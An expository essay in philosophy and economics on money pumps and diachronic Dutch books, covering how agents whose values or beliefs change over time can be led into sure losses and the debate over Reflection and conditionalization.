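# Exploitability of agents whose future values depend on their present actions

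## Changing values, choices over time and sure loss

People's values change over their lives, often because of their own choices. Someone who trains for a profession, has a child or moves to another country may come to want different things as a result. Philosophers and economists who study decisions over time have found that an agent whose values change can make a series of choices that each look good to it at the time but together lead to a *sure loss*, an outcome that is worse, however the world turns out, than another the agent could have reached by choosing differently. An agent is *exploitable* if some possible sequence of offers would lead it to a sure loss through its own choices.

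The standard illustration is the *money pump*, a sequence of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. In the earliest examples, the agent's values do not change. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells one from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post, for its pay, to the full professorship. The candidate slips the dean $20 for each move to a preferred contract, and after three moves is back at the original contract with $60 less. This works because the candidate's preferences run in a circle. An agent whose values change can be exploited even if its preferences are orderly at every moment, because their order differs from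 one moment to another.

### Preference, utility and dominance

An agent *prefers* one thing to another if it wants the first more. The *utility* of a thing is a number representing how much the agent wants it. An agent unsure of an act's result can calculate the act's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. The student puts the chance of admission at 40 per cent and assigns a utility of 20 to being admitted, −10 to being rejected and 0 to not applying. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is higher than the 0 for not applying, so the student should apply.

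Utility is not the same as money. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* illustrates this with a dollar found on the street, which pleases a millionaire less than it pleases a homeless person. For small sums the difference hardly matters, so the ticket examples below treat each pound as adding the same utility.

A *decision tree* is a diagram of a series of choices, with a square at each point where the agent has to choose and a branch for each option. The student's tree might have one square for whether to apply and a later one for whether to accept a place. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. A lottery ticket with a £5 note attached dominates the same ticket without the note. Almost every theory of rational choice rules out taking a dominated option in a single decision, and a sure loss looks like the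 same mistake spread over several decisions.

### Learning, and changing one's values

A person's preferences can change without a change in values. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone who must choose between two lottery tickets and does not care which, then learns that the left one is the winner and prefers it. The person wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference *fundamental* if no other preference of the agent's grounds or justifies it. *Value change* is a change in fundamental preferences, meaning what an agent wants for its own sake, rather than in the agent's beliefs about how to get it.

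News can change a person's values without giving any reason for the change. In one example, a sociable person reads a letter reporting the death of someone they loved, and afterwards no longer cares for company. Nothing in the letter bears on whether parties are worth going to.

Learning one's own tastes is a harder case. Models of the kind in *Preference Discovery* describe agents who know every objective feature of a good but still have to try it to learn how much they value it. Someone who discovers that they dislike jazz looks much like someone who stops liking it, but the difference matters for exploitation. A person with coherent beliefs cannot expect a discovery to shift their preferences in a particular direction on average, because someone who expected to find opera better than jazz would already lean towards opera. By contrast, a person can be confident that their values will have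 reversed by next year without changing what they want today, and a seller who also knows this can plan around the reversal.

According to an influential view in economics, fundamental preferences do not change. A heroin addict has a constant taste for euphoria, but each dose makes further euphoria harder to produce, so the same taste can look like a new craving. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin plainly acts on the nervous system, in which preferences reside, and that the hidden goods needed to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace. Nearly any behaviour will fit a stable-taste model if one adds enough goods, though methodologists on both sides only sometimes find this objection convincing. An agent can pay twice for nothing under either description, but the stable-taste view would remove the puzzle over whose standard measures the loss, because the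 agent's standard would never change.

Value change is *endogenous* when the agent's own choices cause it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and the police almost none, so with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people tend to take on the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work would suit her present ones.

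Fernando's pension scheme lets him make an irreversible choice to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to opt in, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His preferences will change whether or not he opts in, so he can only prepare for the change, unlike Aneri, who can avoid hers by taking the other job.

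### Two ticket pumps

Pettigrew's own money pump has the same structure as Fernando's. A friend has two spare tickets for this evening, one for *Hamilton* and one for *In the Heights*. In the morning the recipient prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little for that ticket, though he could have had the other for free. By the afternoon he has changed his mind, and he pays a little more to switch to *In the Heights*. After two payments, he has a ticket he could have taken for free in the morning and kept for free in the afternoon.

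In that story the change of mind just happens, but a small alteration makes the agent bring it about. Suppose an agent holds an opera ticket that it values at £40, and it values a ticket for a jazz concert at £60. A seller offers to swap the opera ticket for a jazz ticket for £10. The agent accepts, because it gains £20 in ticket value for £10 in cash. The seller then invites it to a free listening session that will reverse the two values, so that the agent will value opera at £60 and jazz at £40. The agent attends. The seller now offers the opera ticket back for another £10, and the agent accepts because, by its new values, it again gains £20 in ticket value. It ends up with the opera ticket it started with and £20 less.

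The seller could charge more than £10 each time. If the agent prefers jazz by an amount *d* before the session and opera by an amount *e* afterwards, it will pay any first fee below *d* and any second fee below *e*. The seller can therefore take any total below *d* + *e*, which here is £40. If a second session could make the agent prefer jazz again, the seller could repeat the process.

### What the pump needs

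Five things have to be in place for this to work, and it is worth taking them away one at a time.

For the loss to be sure, the agent has to value money the same way throughout. Gustafsson points out that losing money is not irrational for someone who does not prefer having more of it. Suppose the listening session also made the agent stop caring about money. It would willingly pay the second £10, and by its new values it would end up as well off as if it had kept all its money. It would be worse off only by its old values. The payment can take some other form, such as an afternoon of the agent's time, provided the agent cares about it both before and after the change. Gustafsson's general term for this is a *souring*, a version of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If the pump runs for long, the seller will also have to lower the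 fee, because each pound matters more to an agent with few left.

The seller has to know how the agent's preferences change. A seller who did not would have no reason to hold back the opera ticket, and might well offer jazz to someone who had just come to prefer opera. The agent would then have bought one ticket it wanted, or refused one it did not want. However, Gustafsson insists that the seller must not rely on anything hidden from the agent, because losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. A seller who conceals what the session does to people is deceiving them, so the interesting pump is one in which both parties know that the session reverses tastes.

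Even a well-informed seller can profit from these trades only if competition is limited. If the swap costs the seller nothing, competitors will offer it for £9, then £8, until the fee approaches zero. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, even if her preferences shift over time and she is wrong about her own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit the same consumer. Trading costs weaken the protection that competition gives her. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that, with such costs, these losses become plausible only if people misjudge what they will later do.

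The theorem usually does not apply to tastes shaped by one's own earlier choices, because it assumes time-separable preferences, which means roughly that what a person gets from consumption at one time does not depend on what she consumed at another. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, address some of the cases it leaves out. They let a consumer's second-period tastes depend on what she consumed in the first period, and they say that her tastes have changed if she then ranks the remaining options differently from the way her first-period self ranked them. In general she is open to a money pump. But for certain families of preferences she buys exactly what someone with a single, unchanging utility function would buy, and then no sequence of market trades can impoverish her, so value change alone is not enough for exploitation. In their worked example she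 spends half her wealth in the first period whether or not she foresees the change, and the change alters only how she divides the rest.

A sure loss also requires that the agent can trade again. If the box office closes after the session, the agent has spent £10 and holds a jazz ticket it now values at £40. It would have done better by its new values to keep the opera ticket, but it did well by its old ones, since it gave up a £40 ticket and £10 for a £60 ticket. Because the trade was a loss only by the new values, it was not a sure loss. This makes Fernando's pension scheme look more attractive, because the clause that stops him from changing his mind also stops anyone from charging him for doing so. However, it leaves the retired Fernando making a donation he no longer wants to make.

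Finally, the agent has to ignore what is coming. The *Dynamic Choice* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a money pump in which a man trades computers in a circle and loses a dollar each time, and it calls the offers "unanticipated". An agent can ignore the future by treating each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice, or by forming a plan and wrongly assuming that its later self will carry it out, as a *naive planner* does.

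Suppose instead that the agent works backwards through the tree, as a *sophisticated planner* would. It sees that if it swaps to the jazz ticket and attends the session, it will pay to swap back and end with the opera ticket and £20 less. By its present values, that outcome is worth £40 − £20 = £20. Swapping to jazz and skipping the session is worth £60 − £10 = £50, and keeping the opera ticket is worth £40. So the agent swaps to jazz, declines the invitation and loses nothing. If the reversal were unavoidable, the agent would know that it would later swap back, so it would refuse the first trade and keep the opera ticket, worth £40. In this example, being able to avoid the change is worth £10 to an agent with foresight.

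Foresight does not protect agents from every money pump. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that works on agents with circular preferences who plan ahead, provided the seller is persistent enough. But the opera and jazz pump works only if the agent doesn't look ahead. Without a seller, the agent keeps its money but is just as exploitable, because it would still fall for the offers if they came. Foresight removes that disposition, at least for this sequence of offers.

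### The direction of change

Endogenous change also raises the question of which way the agent's choices push its values. In the example, the agent acquires a jazz ticket and then comes to prefer opera. Many real changes go the other way, towards what the agent already has. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls preferences *adaptive* when people value their actual situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they lived in one of those alternatives. Preferences are *anti-adaptive* when being in a situation makes people value it less.

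Von Weizsäcker's model concerns a consumer whose tastes depend on her past consumption. She moves along what he calls an improvement path, on which her situation at each point is no worse, by her tastes at that point, than it was a moment before. With anti-adaptive tastes, such a path can lead back to where it started. She leaves her first situation for a better one, then comes to value the first more, so returning to it counts as another improvement. With adaptive tastes, every step away makes the old situation less attractive, so she never goes back to it. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that improvement sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

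Two of Pettigrew's characters differ in this respect. Aneri's values would adapt to police work, so a seller who hoped to charge her for joining and again for leaving would probably collect only the first fee. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that meets her present literary standards, but she knows that writing it will raise those standards beyond what the novel can satisfy. Her change is anti-adaptive, which makes people like her especially vulnerable to a money pump.

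In von Weizsäcker's model only consumption changes tastes, so this protection does not cover a seller who can change them in another way, such as through the listening session. An agent that would have grown fonder of jazz by holding a jazz ticket is still exploitable if someone can offer it an experience that shifts its tastes towards opera.

### Regret, bad luck and the price of changing

Cheragh's case also shows why regret is a poor guide to sure loss. If she writes the novel, she will wish she had not, but if she does not write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Since she will regret either choice, her regret cannot show that the other was better. The agent with the opera ticket, by contrast, may feel no regret, because after every trade it holds the ticket it likes best. It will notice its loss only if it adds up what it has paid.

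Bad luck is also different from a sure loss. The student who applies to university has a 60 per cent chance of wasting the effort and ending up worse off than by not applying, but the effort might not be wasted, and applying was a good bet. In an example of Pettigrew's, by contrast, someone makes two bets that together lose money whatever Andi's height. This person is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and they will accept £4 for a bet that costs them £10 if Andi is under six feet. These trades leave them £5 down at the start. If Andi is under five feet, the two £10 payouts cancel, and if Andi is over six feet, there are no payouts, so in both cases they stay £5 down. If Andi is in between, they pay out £10 and end £15 down.

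Knowingly paying to change one's own values is the case most easily confused with being pumped. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and wishes he valued it a little less. He is fairly sure that spending time with his friend Gail, who strikes a better balance, would move him in that direction. If he paid £20 for dinners with her and came away slightly more frivolous, he would have got what he paid for. Similarly, an agent might hold an opera ticket, prefer jazz, and wish it loved opera. It pays £20 for a listening session, keeps its ticket throughout, and comes to love opera. It ends in the same state as the pumped agent, with an opera ticket, a love of opera and £20 less. But it has suffered no sure loss, because it had no cheaper way to get there. The pumped agent could have kept its £20 by going to the free session with its opera ticket and refusing both swaps. An agent's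 final state therefore cannot show on its own whether the agent suffered a sure loss, because that also depends on the other paths through the decision tree.

### Three measures of loss

So far "worse" has had a fairly intuitive meaning. Every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer in the ticket examples, but in other cases reasonable readings give different answers.

The crudest test for a loss is whether the agent has the same goods as before and less money. This is easy to check but sometimes wrong. Someone might pay £10 to swap one painting for another, enjoy the new one for a year, tire of it, and pay £10 to swap back. They have the original painting and £20 less, but they have also had a year's pleasure that they would otherwise have missed, so the £20 looks like rent. The ticket cases avoid this problem because a ticket is no use to anyone until the evening. The test can also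 miss real losses that involve no money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Broome the case of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain. Submission to God and the life of a son may be values that nobody can weigh against each other, so each decision is defensible when Abraham makes it. Even if his values never change, he ends up worse off than if he had refused to set out, because he has damaged his son's trust.

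A better measure is how well off the agent is at each time, as if its earlier and later selves were separate people. Pettigrew applies this measure to the theatre tickets. If the recipient had taken *In the Heights* for free and kept it, he would have been at least as well off at every time, and better off in the morning and the afternoon, when he would have kept the money he spent. Brian Hedden, whose argument Gustafsson reports, compares exploitable agents with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up with less than they could have achieved together. Gustafsson objects that in his own money pumps the agent has the same preferences at every time, so its successive selves ought to be able to coordinate. This objection is strong in the case of the candidate in the dean's office, but much weaker in the case of someone who wants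 *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon, because those two selves want different things.

This second measure is incomplete for endogenous change because which selves exist depends on what the agent does. If the agent never attends the session, the opera-loving self never exists, and there is no fact about how well things go for it. The third measure sets aside which selves exist at which times. It tests whether the outcome is worse according to every set of values the agent might end up with. The figures for the opera and jazz case are below. Each entry is the value of the final ticket minus the fees paid.

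| Course of action | By the original values | By the reversed values |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the opera ticket, refuse every trade | £40 | £60 |
| Swap to jazz and keep the jazz ticket | £50 | £30 |
| Swap to jazz, attend the session, swap back | £20 | £40 |

In every column, the pumped agent does £20 worse than it would have done by refusing every trade. This is the strongest sense in which it has suffered a sure loss. The standard is demanding, and becomes more so as the list of candidate values grows. If the list includes a possible future in which the agent becomes an ascetic and no longer cares about money, then by those values it has lost nothing. Someone therefore has to decide which values belong on the list before applying the third measure.

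Each of the other two courses scores highest in one column. An agent that judges by its original values should swap to jazz and keep the jazz ticket, but that is the worst of the three courses by the reversed values. One could also take a weighted average of the columns, which is the kind of answer Pettigrew favours. If the original values have weight *w* and the reversed values have weight 1 − *w*, keeping the opera ticket scores 60 − 20*w* and keeping the jazz ticket scores 30 + 20*w*, so jazz scores higher only if *w* is more than three-quarters. The pump scores 40 − 20*w*, £20 less than the opera ticket at every weight. All of this relies on money as a common scale for the two sets of values, and such a scale may be hard to find outside simple examples.

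Averaging also does not guarantee that the agent will stop switching. Pettigrew notes that someone who always gives most weight to their current self will shift the weights as time passes, and so may reverse an earlier preference and incur a loss. He does not think this makes the person irrational, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

Aneri's choice is harder than the ticket holder's because neither of her options is worse by every set of values she might have. Conservation suits her current values, but if she joined the police, her values would change to suit police work. To choose, she needs to decide whether to judge what she does by the values she holds now, the values she will hold at the end, or some mixture of the two, and the idea of sure loss does not settle that question.

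## Diachronic Dutch books against changing beliefs

The seller in the opera and jazz example profits by predicting what an agent will want later, and a bookie can also profit by predicting what someone will believe. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens, like the two bets on Andi's height. In a *diachronic Dutch book*, the bookie offers the bets at different times, and the bettor's confidence changes in between. Philosophers have used diachronic Dutch books to defend rules about how beliefs should change. Critics have disputed these arguments for fifty years, and much of their criticism also applies to changes in values.

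### The book against a bad updating rule

The best-known rule for changing beliefs is *conditionalization*. A person's confidence in a claim A *given* some evidence E is her confidence that both are true, divided by her confidence in E. Under conditionalization, when she learns E and nothing else, her new confidence in A should equal her old confidence in A given E.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that tonight's forecast will predict rain, and a 40 per cent chance that it will predict rain and be right. Her confidence in rain, given a forecast of rain, is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80 per cent. If she conditionalizes, she will be 80 per cent confident of rain once she hears such a forecast. But she habitually discounts forecasts when she hears them, so she will be only 60 per cent confident.

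A bookie who knows about this habit can take money from her for certain. David Lewis, in *Why Conditionalize?*, recalls that he wrote the argument in 1972 as a handout for a course. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with his permission. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out, the bookie begins by selling her three tickets before the forecast:

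- a ticket that pays £10 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains, for £4
- a ticket that pays £8 if the forecast does not predict rain, for £4
- a ticket that pays £2 if the forecast predicts rain, for £1

If the forecast predicts rain, the bookie pays her £6 for a ticket on which she owes £10 if it rains. Each price is fair by her own probabilities at the time the bookie offers it. For example, she gives the first ticket a 40 per cent chance of paying £10 and, with her new confidence, gives the last a 60 per cent chance of costing her £10. Her gains and losses are as follows.

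| | Rain forecast, rain | Rain forecast, no rain | No rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +£6 | −£4 | −£4 |
| Second ticket | −£4 | −£4 | +£4 |
| Third ticket | +£1 | +£1 | −£1 |
| Ticket she sells later | −£4 | +£6 | – |
| Total | −£1 | −£1 | −£1 |

The first two tickets amount to an £8 bet on rain, with a refund if the forecast does not predict it. After a rain forecast, she sells the same bet back for £6, because she is then less confident of rain than she had allowed for. These trades alone would lose her £2, but only on nights with a rain forecast. The third ticket makes the loss £1 every night. In general, her loss is the stake multiplied by the probability of the change and by the gap between the two levels of confidence, here £10 × 0.5 × 0.2. If she habitually became overconfident instead, the bookie would take the other side of every bet.

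No diachronic Dutch book can be made against someone who conditionalizes. Skyrms (1993) explains in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that a bettor who trades with her both before and after the evidence comes in can win nothing that he couldn't win by trading only before. If her initial degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, he therefore cannot guarantee a win.

The Dutch book works only if the bookie knows in advance how she will depart from the rule, or at least in which direction. If she has no fixed habit and decides only when the evidence comes in, he cannot choose bets that guarantee her a loss. Van Fraassen made this point, which means the argument counts more against *planning* to break the rule than against breaking it.

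The pieces of evidence she might receive must also not overlap. Dmitri Gallow showed that if they do, a bookie can profit even from someone who conditionalizes. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to come on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and the courier will tell the customer either "Monday or Tuesday" or "Tuesday or Wednesday". Her confidence in Tuesday is now one-third, and conditionalizing on either message would raise it to one-half. A bookie can give her £2 for a ticket that pays £6 if the parcel comes on Tuesday, then sell it back to her for £3 after she gets the message. She could avoid the loss by conditionalizing instead on the fact that the courier sent that message. Evidence of that kind doesn't overlap, because he sends only one message. If he picks a message at random when the parcel is due on Tuesday, her confidence stays at one-third.

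### Reflection and the ten drinks

Both the farmer and the customer can work out in advance that their later confidence will, on average, differ from their present confidence. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, *Reflection*, that forbids this. It requires that a person's confidence in a claim, given that her later confidence in it will be some number *r*, should be *r*. Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of her possible later confidence levels, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The farmer breaks this requirement. Suppose she thinks rain has a 20 per cent chance if the forecast does not predict it. Her present confidence in rain is then 50 per cent, but her expected later confidence is half of 60 per cent plus half of 20 per cent, which is 40 per cent.

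Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book much like Lewis's. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives the example of a person who is certain that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and also certain that having the ten drinks would make her certain that she could. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will have them tonight. Reflection requires her to be certain now that she can drive safely, given that she will later be certain of it. But her confidence in that case is zero.

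While she is sober, the bookie offers her a first bet. She wins £2 if she has the ten drinks and cannot then drive safely, loses £2 if she has them and can, and loses £1 if she does not have them. Since she is certain she could not drive safely after ten drinks, she expects to gain ½ × £2 − ½ × £1, or 50p. If she has the ten drinks, the bookie offers a second bet, on which she wins £1 if she can drive safely and loses £3 if she cannot. She is now certain she can, so she expects to gain £1.

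| | Ten drinks, can drive safely | Ten drinks, cannot drive safely | Fewer drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −£2 | +£2 | −£1 |
| Second bet | +£1 | −£3 | – |
| Total | −£1 | −£1 | −£1 |

If she were certain to have the ten drinks, the bookie would need only two trades. He could buy from her a ticket that pays if she can drive safely, at a time when she thought it worthless, and sell it back when she was sure it would pay. This works like the opera and jazz pump, except that her beliefs change instead of her tastes.

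### The argument, and why most philosophers reject its conclusion

The argument from this table to the conclusion that she is irrational needs four premises:

1. Each bet is acceptable to her when the bookie offers it.
2. The bets together lose, however things turn out.
3. The bookie knows nothing that she does not know.
4. Anyone open to such a set of bets is irrational.

Yet she seems to be thinking about drink and driving in exactly the right way. Maher illustrates this by supposing she is certain to have the ten drinks, perhaps because someone is going to force them on her. Reflection then requires her to be certain, while still sober, that she will be able to drive safely.

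Briggs (2009) collects other cases in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, from David Christensen, a person is about to take a drug called LSQ, whose only effect is to make people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Taking it is no evidence that she can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a person is eating spaghetti and expects to have forgotten the dinner in a year. She will then be only 10 per cent confident that she had spaghetti on this date, because she has it one night in ten, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating it.

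Briggs's own case is closer to the choices of people like Aneri, who might join the police. An agnostic is deciding whether to take a doctorate at a university where all the professors think it is acceptable to choose what to believe. She expects that a few years there would make her a theist. Reflection requires her to treat her enrolment as evidence that God exists.

Satisfying Reflection can also require strange actions. Maher imagines a bet on a coin toss that pays $1 for a correct call and costs $2 for a wrong one. A free and harmless drug will make a person certain of heads or certain of tails, and she has no idea which. If she satisfies Reflection, she must now believe that whichever outcome she becomes certain of will occur, so she should take the drug and bet. But the drug only makes her guess, and a guess at those odds loses 50 cents on average.

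Van Fraassen argued in defence that a probability judgement is a kind of commitment, like a promise, and that a person of integrity stands behind her future commitments. Maher accepts the comparison but thinks it supports the other side. Someone who admits that she might break a promise to marry undermines her word, but someone who thinks it would be foolish to promise to marry a certain person doesn't thereby suggest that she would break the promise. Likewise, the sober partygoer thinks her later confidence would be foolish but doesn't deny that she would act on it.

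If these cases are as convincing as they look, at least one of the four premises is false.

### Whether she would take the first bet

Isaac Levi and Maher reject the premise that each bet is acceptable when offered. The first bet looked good because the agent calculated its value as if no other bet would follow. If she knows that the second offer is coming and that she will accept it when drunk, she can see that taking the first bet would lose her £1 whatever happens, so she refuses it and loses nothing. Maher compares the second bet to a tax on winnings. Someone who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely can reasonably decline an even bet on rain if the government will tax her gains and ignore her losses.

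She might be unsure whether the second offer will come. Let *x* be her probability that it will, if she has the ten drinks. By her sober figures, the first bet is then worth 50p − £1.50 × *x*, so she should take it if *x* is less than one-third. She may then lose £1, but this would be the bad result of a reasonable gamble. Maher remarks that walking past a neighbour's house is not irrational just because it gives the neighbour a chance to shoot you.

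Skyrms noticed that Levi and Maher's reply assumes the bookie will go home if the farmer refuses to bet today. Nothing in Lewis's strategy prevents him from returning after the evidence comes in, and Skyrms shows that this is enough to restore the Dutch book. Suppose the farmer foresees the bookie's plan and refuses the first three tickets. If the forecast predicts rain, she will still be willing to sell for £6 a bet that she now thinks will be worth £8 in that case. There is a 50 per cent chance of such a forecast, so refusing costs her £1 on average, the same amount she would lose by accepting.

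The bookie can also make her prefer the sure loss. Suppose he adds 10p in her favour to every trade. If she accepts the first three, she will be 60p down after a rain forecast and 70p down otherwise, an average loss of 65p. If she refuses them, she expects to lose 95p. If she foresees this, she will therefore choose the sure loss. The bookie's threat to come back is also credible. If he started with the same beliefs as the farmer and conditionalizes, he will value the bet at £8 after a rain forecast and will be glad to buy it for £6.

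Skyrms was writing about rules for updating on evidence, but the same change works against Maher's partygoer. If she refuses the first bet and the bookie comes back anyway, she will accept the second bet if she is drunk. While sober, she is certain that the second bet would cost her £3, so with a 50 per cent chance of getting drunk, she expects to lose £1.50 by refusing the first. Taking the first bet limits her loss to £1, which makes it decent insurance. She could do better only by stopping her drunken self from betting at all, for instance by leaving her money with a friend.

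Briggs calls Skyrms's answer compelling, and Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, also finds it convincing. It shows that looking ahead does not always protect an agent. However, the sober partygoer makes the best choice she can, and her loss is unavoidable only because of what her less sensible later self will do at midnight. Skyrms did not think his result settled what rationality requires. He agreed with Levi and Maher that in some situations people should not stick to conditionalization regardless of the consequences.

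### Whether the loss is certain

The tables above assume that nobody is mistaken about what has happened. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that van Fraassen's argument depends heavily on this assumption. The bookie is supposed to offer the last bet if and only if the person's confidence has changed. If he wrongly thinks the partygoer has kept her sober opinions, he will not offer the second bet, and she will keep the £2 she won on the first. She might also be wrong about her own mind. Rescorla's example is a defence lawyer who is quite sure that his client is guilty but has persuaded himself that he isn't sure.

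Lewis's argument has a similar gap. Suppose the forecast predicts rain, but the farmer and the bookie both mishear it and become certain that it did not. The bookie does not make his last trade, and if it then rains, the farmer makes £3 on her first three tickets.

Rescorla closes this gap with a small change to the last bet. The bookie offers it regardless of what he and the farmer now believe, and cancels it if the forecast did not in fact predict rain. If the farmer is certain that the forecast did not predict rain, she expects the bet to be cancelled and has no reason to refuse it. The payoffs now depend only on the forecast and the weather, and the farmer loses £1 in every case, even when she and the bookie are both wrong. Rescorla proves that a bookie can construct such a book against any fixed updating rule except conditionalization, and that he cannot construct one against a person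 who conditionalizes and whose starting confidence obeys the laws of probability.

The second half of this result holds even if the person violates Reflection. If people can be mistaken about their own minds, someone can think "if I become confident of this, I will probably be wrong" and still conditionalize on whatever evidence she receives. No Dutch book of Rescorla's kind works against her. Rescorla concludes that violating Reflection does not in itself expose anyone to a sure loss.

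This conclusion is right, but it does not help the partygoer, because she does not conditionalize. Her confidence that she can drive safely, given that she has ten drinks, is zero, but after drinking them she will be certain that she can. Rescorla's repair therefore works against her too. The bookie can offer the second bet at the end of the evening, regardless of what anyone believes about how much she drank, and cancel it if she did not have the ten drinks. She loses £1 in every case. People who distrust their future selves escape a sure loss only if their distrust is mistaken and they will in fact update well.

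Later work has extended the theorems without changing this picture. *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a Dutch book argument that includes Rescorla's as a special case. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2025) extends both halves of the result to evidence that had a prior probability of zero, such as an exact reading of a quantity that could take any value in a range. *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* (Rooyakkers 2025) deals with plans for revising beliefs that a person either holds or does not hold, rather than holding them to some degree.

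### What the bookie knows

Gustafsson requires that the seller in a money pump not rely on anything hidden from the agent, and Christopher Hitchcock applied the same test to Dutch books. This test explains some of the cases against Reflection. To profit from the spaghetti eater, a bookie could sell her a ticket for £9.90 that pays £10 if she eats spaghetti tonight, then buy it back next year for £1. But he may have to remember something she has forgotten, so the trade reveals poor memory rather than faulty reasoning.

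The test does not help with LSQ, as Hitchcock acknowledged. The drug leaves its user's memory intact and changes only how she interprets the facts, so a bookie who does not take it has no information that she lacks. The same is true of the partygoer if she remembers her sober opinion but no longer shares it. Even if the bookie and the bettor both know the whole plan from the start, the bookie will still profit.

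### Disagreeing with oneself

The remaining premise is that anyone open to such a book is irrational. Christensen objects that the bookie exploits a disagreement, and that disagreements are not always anyone's fault. Suppose a husband is 70 per cent confident that it will rain on Saturday and his wife is 40 per cent confident. A bookie sells him a ticket for £7 that pays £10 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from her for £4. The tickets cancel out, so the couple lose £3 whatever the weather. Neither has been irrational, and nobody would tell them that they must agree about the weather. Christensen thinks that one person at two times is in the same position, since believing something on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday is different from believing both at once.

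Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers do, because otherwise she could not plan or draw conclusions from what she learned before. The farmer's case gives this some support. Her habit is odd because she can see now that it conflicts with her own view of what forecasts show, and she could presumably drop it. But although the need to plan is a reason to want one's later self to be reasonable, it does not justify agreeing with a later self who will not be. The partygoer, for example, plans better by expecting to be wrong.

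Briggs tries to separate incoherence from self-doubt with a *suppositional test*. Under this test, a person is incoherent if the bets she actually ends up accepting would lose in every possible situation, including situations in which her beliefs are different. Otherwise, she merely doubts herself. If the partygoer stays sober, she holds only the first bet. That bet would have paid £2 if she had drunk the ten drinks and been unable to drive safely, so by the test she is only self-doubting.

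Briggs blocks the farmer from using the same defence by assuming that she cannot be mistaken about her evidence. The defence would be that, when the forecast does not predict rain, she holds three tickets that would have made her £3 if it had predicted rain and rain had followed. Under this assumption, once she has learned that the forecast did not predict rain, situations in which it predicted rain no longer count, and her tickets lose in all the others. She is therefore incoherent by this test, as Briggs wanted.

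Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that people sometimes have evidence about their own confidence too. Suppose the partygoer will know, at the end of the evening, whether she is certain that she can drive safely. By Briggs's reasoning, we must then also ignore situations in which her confidence is different. In every remaining situation she loses £1, whether she stays sober and makes one bet or drinks and makes two, so she now counts as incoherent under the test. But the only change is that she will know how confident she is, and it is hard to see how this could turn harmless self-doubt into incoherence.

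In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted this result and proposed that a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize. Mahtani replies with the example of a spectator at a chess match. A reliable master tells the spectator that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator runs through the possibilities quickly, gets the right answer, and is confident but not certain that she has reasoned correctly. It would be harsh to call her incoherent for allowing that she might have made a mistake.

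In the published version of the paper, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), Mahtani concludes that philosophers should reject all such arguments, including the one for conditionalization, because nothing separates the good ones from the bad ones. Rescorla agrees that Briggs's test fails but thinks his own theorems provide the missing distinction. The theorems do distinguish between the rules, but they can't be used to tell who is to blame for departing from conditionalization, because the farmer and the partygoer both depart from it.

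### Who is at fault

Maher offers a better way to assign blame, based on whether the person chose the change. He proves that, other things being equal, an act that leads to a change violating Reflection never has a higher expected utility than an act that avoids such a change. "Other things being equal" means, roughly, that the acts matter only through the choices that follow them, and that the person would learn at least as much by avoiding the change. The drug that makes people certain about a coin toss meets these conditions, so she is irrational if she takes it in order to bet, but not if she merely expects that it would mislead her.

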